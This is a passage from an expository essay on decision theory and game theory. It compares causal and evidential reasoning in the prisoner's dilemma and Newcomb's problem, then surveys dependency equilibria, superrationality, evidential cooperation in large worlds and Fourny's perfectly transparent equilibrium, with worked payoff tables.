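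In Newcomb's problem, the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict the choice. A good process would be to build a replica of the agent, place it in the same situation and see whether it takes its thousand. Another person facing the same choice is already a replica, though often a poor one, so each prisoner plays the part of the predictor in the other's Newcomb problem.

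If this is right, people can't treat the two problems differently. Anyone who takes the thousand from the predictor because the million is already there or not should also defect against a twin, and anyone who cooperates with a twin should decline the thousand. Lewis also denies that such cases are too strange to matter, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. His argument implies that accepting the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma requires the same philosophical commitments as taking the thousand, though it doesn't establish that CDT is correct.

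Other causal theorists have said more precisely what it means to keep Bob's act fixed. Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed that an agent should weight outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I defected, Bob would cooperate". James Joyce later distinguished two ways in which Ann might suppose that she defects. She might treat it as something she has learned and revise her opinion of Bob accordingly, or she might imagine making it true and ask what that would cause. In the second case her opinion of Bob stays the same, because nothing she does in her sealed room affects him. Causal theorists hold that the second kind of supposing is right for making decisions. In games, it gives the comparison that the standard equilibria require.

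Frahm objects to this comparison. He argues that nobody's strategy is fixed before the players decide and everybody's is fixed afterwards, so he questions how Bob's could be fixed while Ann is still free to choose hers. But Lewis holds fixed whatever Ann's choice doesn't causally affect, which includes Bob's choice whether he makes it before hers, after it or at the same time. Frahm also allows players to treat their choices as independent when they have only beliefs, not knowledge, about each other's strategies. His objection therefore helps Ann when she faces an exact copy, since she knows that the copy will do whatever she does, but it offers less to someone with a vague idea of how distant aliens reason.

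### Is the twins argument a fallacy?

The economist Ken Binmore has defended the standard answer more bluntly. He objects to superrational reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, often called the twins argument, which says that the players should cooperate because they will choose alike. In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls this kind of reasoning the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes its invention to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

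In a later essay, *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) explains what he thinks is wrong with such arguments. When he was naughty as a child, his mother used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He agrees that it would be bad, but he was only one person, and if his behaviour wasn't going to affect anyone else's, he sees no reason to care what would happen if it did. He thinks Spinoza and Kant made the same mistake. What everybody else is doing can sometimes be an excellent reason to do it too, as when one decides which side of the road to drive on, but a driver is then responding to what others do and doesn't imagine that they will follow her if she changes sides.

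Binmore's criticism succeeds against one version of the twins argument. The premise that Ann and Bob will choose alike doesn't imply that they will cooperate, because they would also choose alike if both defected. Nor does it imply that Ann can make Bob cooperate. But a careful evidentialist claims only that Ann's cooperating would be strong evidence that Bob cooperates, and that she should choose the act with the better expectation. To call this a fallacy, Binmore has to assume that what others would do doesn't matter unless one can affect it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

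He can also argue from what payoffs mean. Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, says that economists use utility to describe a person's choices, not to measure happiness, and that someone who chooses consistently acts as if she were maximising utility. On this reading, Ann's payoffs of 3 and 2 mean that she would defect if she knew that Bob was cooperating, and her payoffs of 1 and 0 mean that she would defect if she knew that he was defecting. Since she would defect in either case, it seems inconsistent for her to cooperate just because she doesn't know which case she is in.

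A student who argues that studying is pointless because he will either pass or fail anyway is reasoning in the same way, and he is wrong. Everyone accepts that this form of argument fails when the facts in question depend on the act. Causal theorists say that it fails for the student only because studying causes people to pass, and that it works for Ann because she has no effect on Bob. Evidentialists say that it fails for both the student and Ann, because each one's act changes the probabilities. An evidentialist can consistently cooperate while she doesn't know Bob's choice, even if she would defect on learning it, whatever it was. Once she knows his choice, her own is no longer evidence about it, and that evidence was what made cooperating worthwhile. Defining payoffs in terms of choice doesn't tell us whether causal or evidential dependence is the kind that matters.

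### Causal and probabilistic independence

The standard answer seems plausible partly because it is easy to confuse causal independence with probabilistic independence. Frahm quotes Bernheim's claim that in a non-cooperative game two agents' choices are "by definition independent events; they cannot affect each other". But events that cannot affect each other can still be probabilistically dependent. If two calculators of the same model, in different cities, receive the same sum, neither can affect the other, but anyone who reads the answer on one learns what is on the other. Similarly, Bob's choice can be causally independent of Ann's and still be much more probable given one of her choices than given the other. Treutlein suggests that in ECL this dependence comes from the similarity of the agents' decision procedures and situations, and that it could be seen as a logical dependence, which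 may not need a common cause in the physical past.

Game theorists don't have to deny any of this, and many no longer do. Frahm notes that Brandenburger and Dekel dropped the independence requirement from rationalizability, and that Brandenburger and Friedenberg studied correlation that arises from the players' beliefs rather than from an outside signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that other agents' acts are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". This suggests that Ann should use ordinary decision theory in games, but it leaves open whether that theory is causal or evidential, because her own act could be evidence about a fact she can't change.

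The distinction therefore refutes the inference from the lack of contact to the claim that Ann's choice can't be evidence about Bob's. It doesn't refute Lewis's argument, since he would defect even if he were certain that both players would decide alike. But he has to defend the premise that such certainty gives Ann no reason to cooperate, even though she would then be certain to get only 1 if she defected. He can defend it by pointing out that defecting dominates cooperating.

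An evidentialist has to defend the opposite premise, that evidence about an outcome one can't influence is a reason to act. Unlike Lewis, she also needs a factual premise, that *p* exceeds *q* by enough. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the gap must be more than 1/2. In a large universe, a much smaller gap might be enough, but some gap must remain when she decides, after she has taken into account everything she already knows about how she and others reason. If her choice adds nothing to that knowledge, *p* and *q* are equal, and she should defect by her own theory too.

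## Can an equilibrium rest on what one's own choice reveals about the others?

For an evidentialist to cooperate in the standard prisoner's dilemma, *p* must exceed *q* by more than 1/2, but the tests for Nash and correlated equilibrium don't use *q*. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised an equilibrium concept that does. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he wanted to show that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational without changing the payoffs, repeating the game or threatening sanctions. He had thought of the concept in 1982 but dismissed it because it seemed to require each player's act to cause the other's.

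### One table for both players

In Ann and Bob's game, a joint probability distribution is a table of four probabilities, one for each combination of buttons. The table implies how likely Bob is to cooperate given each of Ann's acts, and how likely Ann is to cooperate given each of his. These conditional probabilities determine the conditional expected utility of each player's acts. The table is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability maximizes its player's conditional expected utility.

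Here is one such table:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Ann cooperates with probability 1/2, and Bob also cooperates in three quarters of those cases, so *p* is 3/4. By the same reasoning, *q* is 1/4. Her expected payoff is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 if she cooperates and 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5 if she defects, so a rational player might do either. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Bob.

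As with correlated equilibrium, the probabilities describe what the players believe. Treutlein, who extended the concept to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), points out that agents who actually randomised in separate regions of the universe would do so independently.

If a player might choose either act in an equilibrium, both acts must be worth exactly the same to that player. The table for exact copies, with a 50% chance that both cooperate and a 50% chance that both defect, does not meet this condition, because it gives defecting a positive probability although cooperating is worth more.

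Spohn found two families of dependency equilibria in this game. In one, each player cooperates with the same probability *x*, anywhere from 0 to 1, and expects a payoff of 1 + *x*. Whenever *x* is strictly between 0 and 1, the gap between *p* and *q* is 1/2. The table above shows the case where *x* is 1/2.

The other family is lopsided. At one extreme, three outcomes each have probability 1/3: both cooperate, only Ann cooperates, or both defect. If Ann cooperates, Bob is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so she gets 1 on average. If she defects, he certainly defects too, and she again gets 1. Bob expects 2 from either act, twice as much as Ann. Neither can raise their conditional expected utility by choosing differently.

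### Acts that nobody takes

The definition has a problem when both players are certain to cooperate. To find *q*, one divides the probability that Ann defects and Bob cooperates by the probability that Ann defects. If she is certain to cooperate, this divides by zero. The table then doesn't determine her expected payoff from defecting, so one can't check whether cooperating is better.

Spohn solves this by approaching the table through a sequence of others. For each whole number *r* above 1, the sequence has a table in which both cooperate with probability 1 − 1/*r* and both defect with probability 1/*r*. When *r* is 10, for example, these probabilities are 90% and 10%. In every table, Bob does whatever Ann does, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. As *r* grows, the tables approach the one in which both certainly cooperate, while the advantage of cooperating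 stays at 1. Mutual cooperation therefore counts as a dependency equilibrium.

The intermediate tables don't have to be equilibria. In the final table, only cooperating has a positive probability, so only cooperating has to be a best act. Spohn's original version also required every combination of acts to have a positive probability at each step. Moving a probability of 1/*r*² to each combination in which the players differ meets this requirement and makes *q* equal to 1/(*r* + 1), which still shrinks to zero. Later versions require only that each player has some chance of doing each act.

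In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give an essentially equivalent definition that replaces the sequence with layers of belief. In the top layer, Ann is certain that both players cooperate. A lower layer contains what she would believe if she found herself defecting, namely that Bob was defecting too. This version makes it clearer that Ann must have a view about what her own defection would show, even though she is sure she won't defect.

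Writers still disagree about details such as how to treat acts with zero probability. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter treatment, under which some Nash equilibria would no longer count as dependency equilibria. Under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation.

### Agents with different values

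Treutlein applies dependency equilibrium to his game with two equally likely types of player, in which a generous act gives 2 to everyone and a selfish act gives 3 to every player of one's own type. The only Bayesian Nash equilibrium is for everyone to act selfishly, because each player takes the others' contributions as fixed, and they cancel when she compares her two options. In a dependency equilibrium they don't cancel, because she expects different contributions from the others depending on what she does.

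If there are *m* other players, each player expects 2 + 2*m* when everyone is generous and 3 + 1.5*m* when everyone is selfish. Generosity is better when *m* is above 2. With one other player, generosity can't be part of any dependency equilibrium of the kind Treutlein considers, because even perfect correlation leaves it worse than selfishness. With ten others, universal generosity is a dependency equilibrium. (Treutlein speaks of ten players here, but his figures fit ten others.)

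Perfect correlation is more than the players need. Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always act alike, which leaves only the other type's behaviour in doubt. Let *p* be the probability that the other type is generous if one's own type is, and *q* the probability that it is generous if one's own type is selfish. Then:

- being generous is worth 2 + *m* + *mp*
- being selfish is worth 3 + 1.5*m* + *mq*

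Generosity is better when *p* − *q* exceeds 1/2 + 1/*m*. With ten others, the gap must exceed 0.6, and with a billion it must still exceed 1/2. But in the game Oesterheld adapted from Hofstadter, the required gap shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

The difference arises because a player's generosity is also evidence that distant players who share her values are being generous, and each of them then contributes 2 to her values instead of 3. If players of the same type don't always act alike, each type can be given its own gap. The condition is then that the gap for the other type must exceed half the gap for one's own type by more than 1/*m*. Both gaps can be tiny in a large enough universe, but one's choice must still be more than half as informative about agents with the other values as about agents with one's own. An evidentialist who mainly resembles agents who share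 her values should therefore be selfish in this game, however many players there are.

### The folk theorem

Treutlein proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it assigns one definite act to each type of each player and every type of every player expects at least as much from it as from a given Bayesian Nash equilibrium. He calls this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games, in which players can sustain a great many outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them.

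The proof generalises the sequence that worked for mutual cooperation:

1. Give a probability of 1 − 1/*r* to everyone following the plan and 1/*r* to everyone playing the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
2. Suppose a player does something the plan doesn't assign to her. She can only be in the second case, so she concludes that the others are playing the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as well.
3. Against those strategies, no act gives her more than the equilibrium does, and the plan gives her at least as much as the equilibrium. So departing from the plan isn't better.
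4. As *r* grows, the probability that everyone follows the plan approaches 1.

Treutlein gives any act that belongs to neither the plan nor the equilibrium a still smaller probability, proportional to 1/*r*², and again has the others play the equilibrium if a player takes such an act.

Spohn had proved the result for two players who know each other's payoffs. He and his colleagues later strengthened it for games with known payoffs and any number of players, showing that a combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for everyone as some other dependency equilibrium, whether or not the other is a Nash equilibrium. They welcome this because it means that what is rational for individuals never rules out what is best for the group. If players also choose only dependency equilibria that they can't all improve on, cooperating becomes the only rational choice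 in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much does the concept rule out?

Dependency equilibria include bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the theorem is less encouraging than it sounds. In the High–Low game, both players want to press buttons with the same label. If both are certain that they will press different ones, Ann thinks that Bob will press Low if she presses High, and High if she presses Low. She expects 0 either way, and so does he. Spohn and colleagues accept that this is a dependency equilibrium. The outcome in which Ann certainly presses High and Bob certainly presses Low is also one, even though either could get a positive payoff by switching alone.

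Rowena and Colin's coin game, in which she wins if the coins match, gives a similar result. If the coins are certain to match, Colin loses whichever side he shows, so he has no reason to change. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, he wins half the time.

Spohn and colleagues prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium expects less than her security level, the most she can guarantee herself with a single definite act. This rules out Ann being certain to cooperate while Bob is certain to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because she would get less than her security level of 1. An outcome that gives everyone more than their security level may still not be an equilibrium, and Spohn and colleagues don't know of a condition that identifies exactly which definite outcomes are equilibria.

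The set of dependency equilibria grows rapidly with the number of players. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) studies the equations that these equilibria must satisfy. Suppose *n* players have two acts each, and each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of acts has a positive probability. These probabilities must add up to 1, and each player's two acts must have the same expected payoff, conditional on the act chosen. This normally leaves 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 − *n* probabilities free, which is 1 with two players, 4 with three and 1,013 with ten. Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, so they leave no probabilities free.

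*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a compromise in which a network specifies which players' choices may depend on each other. This gives Nash equilibrium if the network has no links and dependency equilibrium if it links everyone. Applying it to ECL would still require working out which links exist.

This freedom arises mainly because players can believe almost anything about acts they are certain not to take. Suppose now that Ann and Bob each cooperate except for independent slips, which occur with probability 1/*r*. Bob cooperates with probability 1 − 1/*r* whether Ann cooperates or defects, so defecting is better for her by 1 at every step. As *r* grows, this sequence approaches the same table as before, with both players certain to cooperate, but it gives them no reason to cooperate.

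So whether Ann should cooperate depends on whether she would take her own defection as a sign that Bob was defecting too or as a private lapse, and the final table doesn't settle that. A dependency equilibrium requires only that some suitable sequence exist, not that the sequence describe what the players have reason to believe.

Treutlein's Proposition 41 generalizes this point. If the players' acts are independent in every distribution of the sequence, the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so in separable games each agent again follows only its own values. The folk theorem shows that if agents believed in enough dependence of the right kind, their cooperation would be consistent with those beliefs. Because it assumes that dependence, it can't show that distant agents should cooperate. Treutlein says the equilibrium conditions hardly constrain the outcome.

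A simple version of the ultimatum game illustrates this freedom. One player offers to divide four dollars either 3 to 1 in his own favour or 2 to 2, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. The only Nash equilibrium is that he takes three dollars and she accepts. But offering 2 to 2 is part of a dependency equilibrium if he believes that she will accept it and that there is at least a one in three chance she will reject the uneven split. Spohn and colleagues count this in the concept's favour, because people in experiments often make roughly fair offers. They add that if the first player could divide the money in other ways, every division would be a dependency equilibrium. So the concept can't explain why people choose the fair division, or show that they should.

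### Whose probabilities are they?

The players must also agree about how their choices are connected. When Ann and Bob were no longer exact copies, she put the chance that he would cooperate at 90% if she cooperated and 20% if she didn't, while he put the chance that she would cooperate at 60% if he cooperated and 30% if he didn't. No single table could produce both sets of figures. By Ann's estimates, her cooperation raises the odds that Bob cooperates from 1 to 4 to 9 to 1, which multiplies them by 36. In any table, this multiplier is the same for both players, but by Bob's estimates it is only 3.5. Ann and Bob can therefore each follow evidential decision theory without a mistake and still not be in a dependency equilibrium.

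Spohn and colleagues show that the players are in a dependency equilibrium if they all have the same joint distribution, each knows that the others have it, and each knows that the others maximise conditional expected utility. They admit that this theorem is trivial, but say that the corresponding theorem for Nash equilibrium is too. Their theorem holds for any number of players because it starts from a single distribution that all of them hold. They suggest that players might get the required knowledge from public advice, reasoning or a shared history of learning, but agents in separate parts of the universe can rely only on reasoning.

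Treutlein assumes that all players share the same beliefs about one another's acts, though he considers this too restrictive for agents who neither interact nor simulate each other. The assumption does not undermine his result about Bayesian Nash equilibria in separable games, but it matters a great deal in a dependency equilibrium. He keeps it as a starting point for the analysis, so his model shows what cooperation would look like if the players' beliefs agreed, without giving a reason to expect that they do.

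Spohn and colleagues also describe how a player might reach an equilibrium by thinking alone. She starts with a joint distribution over the players' acts, assumes everyone shares it, and gradually shifts probability towards the acts that do better according to it. If she stops revising, her beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. This requires no contact, but the revision may never end, and players who start from different distributions may reach different equilibria. In the simplest versions, it can also gradually remove the dependence between the players' acts, because the player revises the probabilities of each person's acts separately. Spohn and colleagues prefer a version in which she favours combinations of acts that are best for everyone. They suggest that such beliefs could come from recording which combinations have occurred in actual or imagined play. Agents that cannot interact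 would have only imagined play to draw on, and their records might differ.

### Evidential equilibria and magical thinking

Economists have studied people who reason from their own choice to another person's, but they tend to regard this as a habit or a mistake. Spohn and colleagues say that the concept closest to theirs is the evidential equilibrium of Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami (2015). In al-Nowaihi and Dhami's account, each player has a social projection function, a rule that assigns probabilities to the others' acts given each act of her own, and she uses it to maximise conditional expected utility. The players are in equilibrium if each one's rule correctly predicts what the others do, given what she actually does. This condition doesn't cover the rule's predictions about what the others would do if she acted differently, so beliefs about acts not taken are again largely unconstrained.

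For two players, this gives essentially the same equilibria as Spohn's concept. With three or more, the two concepts differ, because a projection function treats the other players as independent of one another. That would be strange in ECL, since if two distant agents both resemble Ann closely enough for her choice to be evidence about each of them, one would expect their choices to be evidence about each other too. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami treat projection as a shortcut that people use when they are unsure what others will do, and don't claim that rationality requires it.

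Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski (2017) call such reasoning magical thinking, meaning a person's belief that her choice influences her opponent to choose the same. They regard this as an error but derive a model of it from axioms, first for the prisoner's dilemma and then for other symmetric games between two people. They argue that the model matches how people play better than other accounts do. Spohn and colleagues object that someone can treat her choice as evidence about another person's without thinking that it has any influence. The experiments don't settle this, since a person who believes in influence and a careful evidentialist may make the same choice. Even a good match with people's behaviour wouldn't show that distant agents in very different circumstances think alike.

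### Does the dependence need a common cause?

If Ann's choice doesn't influence Bob's, something else has to connect them. Spohn appeals to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two criminals separately. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two may have shaped each other's beliefs and desires over years of committing crimes together. Those beliefs and desires cause each prisoner's choice, so the choices can be correlated although neither affects the other.

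Causal theorists often reply that a decision-maker should treat her own choice as an intervention from outside the causal order. Then nothing in the past explains both her choice and Bob's, and her choice is evidence only about its effects. Spohn objects that choices are caused by the beliefs and desires from which people decide, and that a player can include those causes in her picture of the situation. He distinguishes the value of a decision from the value of the act that carries it out, and holds that a rational agent maximises the first when the two conflict. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she can see herself as having decided to leave the thousand dollars long before the prediction. On this view, her decision causes both the prediction and her act. Spohn presents this as a form of causal reasoning, and he and his colleagues hope that both causal and evidential theorists can accept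 dependency equilibria.

Spohn knew that many readers wouldn't accept this, and wrote a dialogue in which a critic urges a player to break the entanglement and leave the other player in it. Spohn's spokesman answers that a rational agent can change her mind but shouldn't, and that she doesn't need to be forced to carry out her decision because she sees that being committed is rational. This would not satisfy Lewis, since Ann still gains 1 by defecting, whatever Bob has been led to do.

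Even if Spohn is right about the two criminals, his argument doesn't carry over easily to ECL. He says the players' decisions have to stretch over enough time for causal influence to pass between them, and he concedes that if the prisoners' decisions are described as unconnected, joint defection is the only rational solution. No influence has ever passed between the agents in ECL, or ever will. On Spohn's account, they need some other common cause, and it is hard to name one. Similar physical laws and similar evolution might have produced similar minds in both places, but that resemblance isn't a common cause, because no event lies in the past of both.

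The logical dependence that Treutlein suggests doesn't need such an event, though he adds that one could also call the similarity of the agents' decision procedures an abstract common cause. If Ann and a distant copy follow the same procedure with the same inputs, both of their acts depend on the single fact of what it recommends. Ann doesn't know this fact before she decides, because deciding is how she works it out. Ordinary common causes are a more fragile basis for cooperation. If Ann learned enough about the shared past that made her and Bob alike, she could predict his choice from that, and she would learn nothing more about it from her own.

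The logical account is most convincing for exact copies. An alien with different values and a different way of thinking doesn't follow Ann's procedure, so no single fact settles what both of them do. They may still share part of their reasoning, such as an argument about whether to help strangers. Ann would then have to judge how much that argument contributes to each of their choices, and how likely the alien would be to accept it if she rejected it.

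## Can shared reasoning replace the test of deviating alone?

Spohn's concept allows Ann's choice to be evidence about Bob's, but doesn't specify how strong that evidence is. Other theorists make a bolder assumption, that if Ann had reasoned her way to a different button, Bob would have pressed a different button too. On this assumption, Ann would not have changed alone, so they don't ask what she would gain by doing so.

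### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter introduced superrationality in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compares the players to two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who both divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but both get 39 because arithmetic is the same everywhere. He argues that if reasoning alone settles what to do in the prisoner's dilemma, then players in the same position who reason correctly will also reach the same answer, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers that all cooperate, so each cooperates.

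Hofstadter would give Ann this advice even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on her desk. Changing her mind wouldn't change the answers, but it should change what she expects them to be. He calls players superrational if they are rational, expect each other to be rational, expect each other to expect this, and so on indefinitely.

To see what people would do, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends. Each had to choose once, without consulting anyone, and the choice applied to a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15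 each.

Some of the six cooperated for reasons that had nothing to do with superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and predicted six or seven cooperators. His forecast was accurate, but he then took the number as given and calculated that defecting would earn him more. He had used his inclinations as evidence about the others, but once he had made his forecast, he saw his final choice as giving him no further evidence.

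Hofstadter found that nearly all of the twenty friends he wrote to missed the crucial step. They were a small and unusual sample, and he regretted that his letter hadn't stressed how rational the players were. But if clever people who read the same letter don't share this piece of reasoning, we can't assume that distant aliens do.

The comparison with arithmetic also has a weakness. The children write 39 because it is the correct answer, whatever they would like everyone to write. Hofstadter's player first assumes that only one answer is rational, and then identifies it by asking which answer would be best if everyone gave it. But a player convinced that defection is rational should, by the same logic, expect everyone to defect. Hofstadter accepts this and calls his solution "a benign circle of logic". Comparing $57 with $19 helps only a player who hasn't yet decided which answer is rational,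 and a causal theorist thinks dominance already shows that it is defection.

Players who accept the argument can still lose confidence in each other. The logician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, imagined twenty people with a button each. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Ann should hold back only if the chance that all nineteen others do is above 10%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be more than about 89% likely to do so. A slight worry about one person therefore matters, and it grows when Ann realises that everyone else has the same worry. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks quick reasoners are especially prone to it. Everyone holding back is a Nash equilibrium in this game, so the difficulty doesn't come from the test of deviating alone.

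### From an argument to an equilibrium

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny turned Hofstadter's argument into a formal concept for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and exchanging their roles exchanges their payoffs. In the table of a two-player symmetric game, the outcomes in which both players do the same thing lie on the diagonal. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, defines a Hofstadter equilibrium as the diagonal outcome with the highest payoff, which is mutual cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The players can't disagree about which diagonal outcome is best, because each one gives both players the same payoff.

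Restricting players to the diagonal, where both make the same choice, can hurt them. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) gives an example in which two players get 1 each if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. If both follow the same random rule, such as each tossing a coin, they get 1/2 each on average. This is better than 0, but less than the 1 each they get in the two Nash equilibria where they choose differently.

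Tohmé and Viglizzo also describe what the players would have to believe. A player has a superrational type if she is certain that all the others are of her own type, and certain that they will all choose the same act, one that is best for everyone if everyone chooses it. These beliefs alone don't lead her to cooperate, because if Ann is certain that Bob will cooperate, she expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. So Tohmé and Viglizzo add the rule that a superrational player considers only the act she expects from the others. If all the players have superrational types and follow this rule, and exactly one act is best for everyone to choose, they all choose that act.

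They compare their conditions with Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for a Nash equilibrium, which are also demanding. But a player who meets Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions has an ordinary reason for her act, since it is the best response to her beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the added rule forbids Ann from defecting, even though that is the best response to her beliefs. The rule doesn't specify what would happen if she defected, so it describes a superrational player without giving anyone a reason to become one.

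All of this fails when the players' positions differ. In the version of the High–Low game where Ann prefers matching on High and Bob prefers matching on Low, the diagonal outcome that is best for Ann isn't best for Bob, so there is no Hofstadter equilibrium. A shared random rule doesn't help, because Ann would want "always High" and Bob would want "always Low".

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the agents may not have the same options. If one can relieve suffering and another can create art, they can "do the same thing" only in the sense that both acts fit a shared description, such as "generous" or "selfish". Such descriptions work when the agents can benefit each other equally, as in Oesterheld's idealised calculation. If one can provide a hundred times as much benefit as the other, they may agree that everyone should be generous but disagree about how much each should give.

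### Deleting outcomes step by step

Fourny's own solution for asymmetric games is the perfectly transparent equilibrium, which builds on work by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) assumes that all the players are rational, and would still have been rational if any of them had chosen differently. It also assumes that they foresee the outcome, and would have foreseen any other outcome that had occurred instead.

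To find the equilibrium, one works out each player's security level, the most she can guarantee herself. One then deletes every outcome that gives some player less than her security level, recalculates the levels using only the outcomes that remain, and repeats. The standard prisoner's dilemma takes two rounds:

1. Defecting guarantees each player 1. This deletes the two lopsided outcomes, because in each of them someone gets 0.
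2. Of the outcomes that remain, cooperating leads only to 2 and defecting only to 1. The security level is now 2, which deletes joint defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

The first deletion is easy to justify, because if Ann foresaw that she would cooperate and get 0, she would defect and get at least 1, whatever Bob did. To justify the second, suppose she foresees that both will defect. If she had cooperated instead, she would still have been rational and would have foreseen that result, so by the first deletion she couldn't have got 0. Bob would therefore have cooperated too, and she would have got 2 instead of 1.

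This last argument is strange because Bob's own rationality doesn't explain why he would have cooperated if Ann had. He would have gained by defecting. Fourny instead infers Bob's cooperation from Ann's rationality, since her choice would have been foolish if he had defected.

With this method, Fourny can handle games in which the players have different options and payoffs. Here is one of his examples, with Ann's payoffs first:

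| | Bob: Left | Bob: Centre | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Ann's best response whatever Bob does, and Bob's best response to Bottom is Right, so the only Nash equilibrium gives Ann 5 and Bob 6. In Fourny's procedure, Ann can first guarantee herself 5 with Bottom, and Bob can guarantee himself 3 with Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: Top and Left (6, 8), Bottom and Centre (8, 5), and Bottom and Right (5, 6). Among these, Top gives Ann 6, while Bottom might give her only 5, so her guarantee rises to 6, which rules out Bottom and Right. Left now guarantees Bob 8, which rules out Bottom and Centre. Only Top and Left remains, and it is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

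Ann would have preferred Bottom and Centre, which gives her 8. The procedure deletes that outcome because Bob gets only 5 from it and could have chosen Left, which would have forced Ann to choose Top. Each player's security level now depends on how the other would have adapted.

Fourny proves that a finite game has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium if nobody randomises and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. As long as at least two outcomes survive the rounds of deletion, some player still has a choice between two acts. One act guarantees her more than the worst payoff from the other, so the next round deletes at least one outcome. The process therefore ends with one outcome or none.

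He also proves that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. An outcome that was better for one player and worse for none would have met every security level that the equilibrium met, so it would also have survived, but only one outcome can survive.

But a game may have no such equilibrium. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Both get 2 if they both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the crash, which gives 0, is deleted. Going straight then leads only to 3, because the other driver must swerve. Each driver's security level therefore becomes 3, and no outcome gives both of them that much. Under Hofstadter's rule, both would have swerved. Fourny reports that the High–Low game with conflicting preferences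 also has no such equilibrium once the payoffs are changed slightly to remove ties. Of 12 million games tried with three options per player, about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

Fourny says that his theory still gives a result in such cases, which is that no outcome fits its assumptions. That result doesn't help someone who has to choose an action. Conflicts over who should adapt are also likely in ECL, because agents with different values will often prefer different compromises.

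The concept's use in ECL is also limited because it requires players to know everyone's options and payoffs, while ECL agents can only guess at one another's. The procedure also uses only the order of each player's payoffs, so it gives the same result whether Bob gains slightly more from Ann's help than she loses by giving it or a thousand times more. The case for helping distant strangers depends on such differences.

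### A weaker assumption about what would have happened

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, keep the idea that Bob might have acted differently, but assume much less about how. Game theorists usually treat players as opaque, so a player who changes her plan expects the others to keep theirs. Halpern and Pass let players be translucent, so a player may believe that if she switched, the other would switch too. She might expect the other to notice her change of mind. Sealed rooms rule that out, but she could still hold the same belief because she thinks the other reasons as she does.

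They assume that each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, believes that the others believe the same, and so on. They show that players who meet this condition can use any strategy that survives repeated deletion of strategies whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another strategy. In Fourny's three-by-three game, this deletes Middle, since Ann gets at most 3 from it and at least 5 from Bottom. All other strategies survive, including those that lead to the Nash equilibrium and those that lead to Fourny's equilibrium.

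In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating might bring 2 and defecting might bring as little as 1, so neither is eliminated. It is permissible for a translucent player to cooperate if she thinks that Bob would match her, and to defect if she thinks he wouldn't. Halpern and Pass ask Ann to suppose that Bob would still have been rational had she switched. Fourny also asks her to suppose that she herself would have been rational, and he needs this extra premise to show that cooperation is required and not just permitted.

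### What if everyone did the same, or we acted together?

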